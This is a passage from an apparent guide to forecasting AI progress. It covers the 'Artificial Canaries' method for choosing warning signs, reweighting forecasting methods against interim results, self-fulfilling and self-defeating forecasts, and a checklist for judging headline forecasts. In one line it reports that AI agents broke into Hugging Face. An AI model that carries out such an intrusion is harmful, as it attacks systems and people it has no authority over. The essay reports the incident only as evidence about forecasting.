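Publishing the reasons for each revision helps. When Kokotajlo and colleagues moved their dates forward in April, they numbered their reasons, so readers could see that one reason was a switch to METR's newer set of tasks, which changed how the AI systems were measured but not the systems themselves.

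### Warning signs chosen in advance

After a surprising event, people can easily persuade themselves that it fits what they already believed. Choosing the signs beforehand makes this harder. Cremer and Whittlestone (2021), in *Artificial Canaries*, propose a way to find them, named after the canaries that miners used to detect bad air. It has three steps:

1. Ask experts what prevents the event now, and turn each obstacle into a milestone. Experts should answer about the work they know, so a machine-learning researcher describes the limits of methods she uses every day.
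2. Have the experts draw a graph with an arrow from one milestone to another wherever progress on the first makes progress on the second possible.
3. Look for milestones with many outgoing arrows, or bottlenecks that everything after them depends on. These are the canaries.

For the retail event, the milestones might include agents that resist dishonest suppliers, insurance against their mistakes, auditors who accept their records, and higher spending limits. Insurers and auditors will want evidence that the agents are hard to swindle, and so will directors before they raise the limits. More milestones depend on resistance to fraud than on any other, so a private test of it is a better canary than another general benchmark.

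Cremer and Whittlestone tried the method on high-level machine intelligence. Using interviews with 25 experts from several fields, they drew an illustrative graph and picked out three capabilities as canaries. One was flexible memory, which they thought would allow a system to keep learning and to revise old interpretations. Five years later, AI systems do advanced mathematics and week-long software tasks even though continual learning still seems to be largely unsolved. A forecaster who waited for that canary would have missed much of the progress. A demonstration by two people isn't a fair test of the method, but it shows that AI systems can advance without overcoming an obstacle that experts considered fundamental.

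The method has other limits. A canary may give too little warning if the later milestones follow quickly. Cremer and Whittlestone admit that a good map of the obstacles could help researchers remove them sooner. They prefer false alarms to missed warnings, so they suggest a low threshold for calling something a canary.

A sensitive sign might appear in 90 percent of the cases where the event is near and 60 percent of the cases where it isn't. Seeing it would raise a 20 percent forecast only to 27 percent. A stricter sign that appears in 40 and 5 percent of those cases, respectively, would raise the forecast to 67 percent, but it would be absent in 60 percent of the cases where the event is near. A planner can use sensitive signs to decide when to look more closely, and strict ones to decide when to spend a lot of money.

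Sarma and colleagues suggest reassessing long timelines if AI can complete several-week software projects on its own, or if it substantially automates more than half of AI research. Both conditions need tighter wording. By early 2026, agents had completed a few very well-specified projects of that length, so readers could disagree about whether the first condition had been met. Judging the second requires data that only AI companies have and a definition of "substantially".

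The same paper also advises against "trip wires" that set off a response automatically. AI passed professional exams and saturated benchmarks that were meant to last for years, but no single milestone changed policy dramatically. People dispute what a milestone means when it arrives, and the right response depends on circumstances nobody can fully foresee. So a trigger should require a forecaster to review her assumptions by a set date, without fixing her conclusion in advance.

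The forecaster also has to review her estimates often. In early 2026, Sarma and colleagues wrote that AI was well below expert level on FrontierMath and had limited ability to carry out complex security-related operations on its own. By the end of September, AI had scored 94 percent on FrontierMath and agents had broken into Hugging Face.

### Scoring interim predictions

A forecast for 2035 can't be scored for years, but forecasters can pair it with predictions that resolve sooner. Sarma and colleagues recommend forecasting tournaments on milestones six to 24 months away. They cite the researcher Jacob Steinhardt, who tracked forecasts of AI benchmarks from 2021 to 2023. Machine-learning researchers became better calibrated by the second year, but a group of superforecasters kept underestimating progress, so feedback doesn't guarantee improvement.

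A forecaster who averages several methods can use interim results to revise the methods' weights, as well as to calculate Brier scores. She multiplies each weight by the probability that the method gave to what happened, then rescales the weights to add up to one. For example, if the interim question is whether agents will sign $100 million of contracts for some retailer by mid-2027, and they do, the methods that gave this a higher probability gain weight relative to those that gave it a lower one.

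| Method | Old weight | Probability it gave | Product | New weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base rate | 0.1 | 10% | 0.01 | 0.02 |
| Trend | 0.5 | 70% | 0.35 | 0.80 |
| Panel | 0.4 | 20% | 0.08 | 0.18 |

With the new weights, the forecast for the end of 2028 rises from 36 to about 50 percent, before she revises any of the three estimates.

One result has changed the forecast a lot because the rule assumes that one method is right about everything. If she doubts this, she can use the square root of each probability instead, which gives 44 percent. If three interim questions all depend on the same trend, she should not score them as three separate tests. The interim questions must also cover the same stages as the long forecast, so benchmark scores alone are not enough for a question about signing contracts. Sarma and colleagues think the problem of turning short-range records into weights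 for long-range forecasts is unsolved.

### Forecasts that change what they predict

Unlike a weather forecast, a forecast about AI can affect what it predicts. Sarma and colleagues give the example of Moore's law, which began as an observation about chips and became a target for the industry. Companies planned around it because they expected their competitors to keep up with it, and Gordon Moore himself called it "more or less a self-fulfilling prophecy". Forecasts that AGI is near can likewise attract money and staff, which speeds up its development.

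A forecast can also prove wrong because people act on it. Lifland and colleagues use their 2027 dates to argue for an industry-wide pause followed by an international agreement. If they persuaded enough people, their dates would turn out too early, and the forecast would have been useful because it helped cause the delay.

Several slowdowns happened in 2026. In August, OpenAI said it had paused part of the training of its latest models for two weeks, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face*. In September, Reuters reported in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests* that the company had dropped its planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra. Anthropic later delayed its next training run by six weeks. Incidents and test results seem to have caused at least the first two slowdowns, so these cases are weak evidence that forecasts slow AI down.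 But they show that forecasters who assume steady development have to state that assumption.

Pausing training and shelving a release also affect forecasts differently. A pause in training delays the capability itself. Shelving a release delays deployment and leaves outsiders with less to measure, but the model still exists inside the company.

A call for a slowdown may have no effect. Amodei called for one in September, in the middle of METR's assessment, according to ETV Bharat. Anthropic's own development was still unusually fast in October. The Indian Express reports that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and SpaceXAI supported the call, while Nvidia's Jensen Huang and President Trump opposed it. A forecaster should therefore watch training runs and laws more closely than statements.

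The assumption also matters when she combines estimates. The trend estimate of 60 percent in the retail example takes continued development for granted, but the panel may already have allowed for a slowdown. Suppose she gives a serious slowdown a 30 percent chance, and thinks the trend estimate would be 25 percent if one happened. The estimate she should pool is then

$$0.7 \times 60\% + 0.3 \times 25\% = 49.5\%$$

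and the weighted average falls from 36 to 31 percent.

A forecast that assumes no slowdown also gives its author an excuse for a miss, because some company will always have delayed something. Lifland and colleagues assume "no substantial deliberate slowdown", and readers could argue over whether a six-week delay at one company is substantial. A usable definition might count a slowdown as substantial only if at least two of the three leading developers halt their largest training runs for three months, or if a law has the same effect. Nobody should score the forecast as right or wrong if that happens, but the forecaster can't blame a smaller delay for a miss.

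### A checklist for someone else's forecast

Suppose a headline gives a 70 percent chance that AI will run most large companies by 2035. A reader can ask these questions about the forecast, starting with the first, because the others have no definite answers unless the event is clear.

- What observation would settle it, and who decides? "Run" could mean anything from drafting the budget to dismissing the chief executive.
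- Is the forecast about what AI could do, what companies will let it do, or what will happen to society as a result?
- What probability does the forecaster give for 2030, for 2050 and for never? Someone with a real distribution in mind should be able to answer quickly.
- What does the 70 percent assume? Look for phrases such as "if progress continues" and "if AGI is developed", and for any mention of a slowdown.
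- How often have comparable things happened, and what evidence justifies the distance from that base rate?
- How many separate sources of data are there? Five methods that use one company's figures are close to one method.
- Which input is the forecaster least sure of, and how far does the answer move if it is halved or doubled?
- Have the forecaster's earlier predictions beaten a simple rule, such as extending the trend or expecting no change? Count the predictions that people have forgotten as well as the famous ones.
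- What would change the forecaster's mind within the next year? If the forecast has moved before, check whether the reasons were new evidence or a new definition.
- What does the forecaster gain if people believe it?
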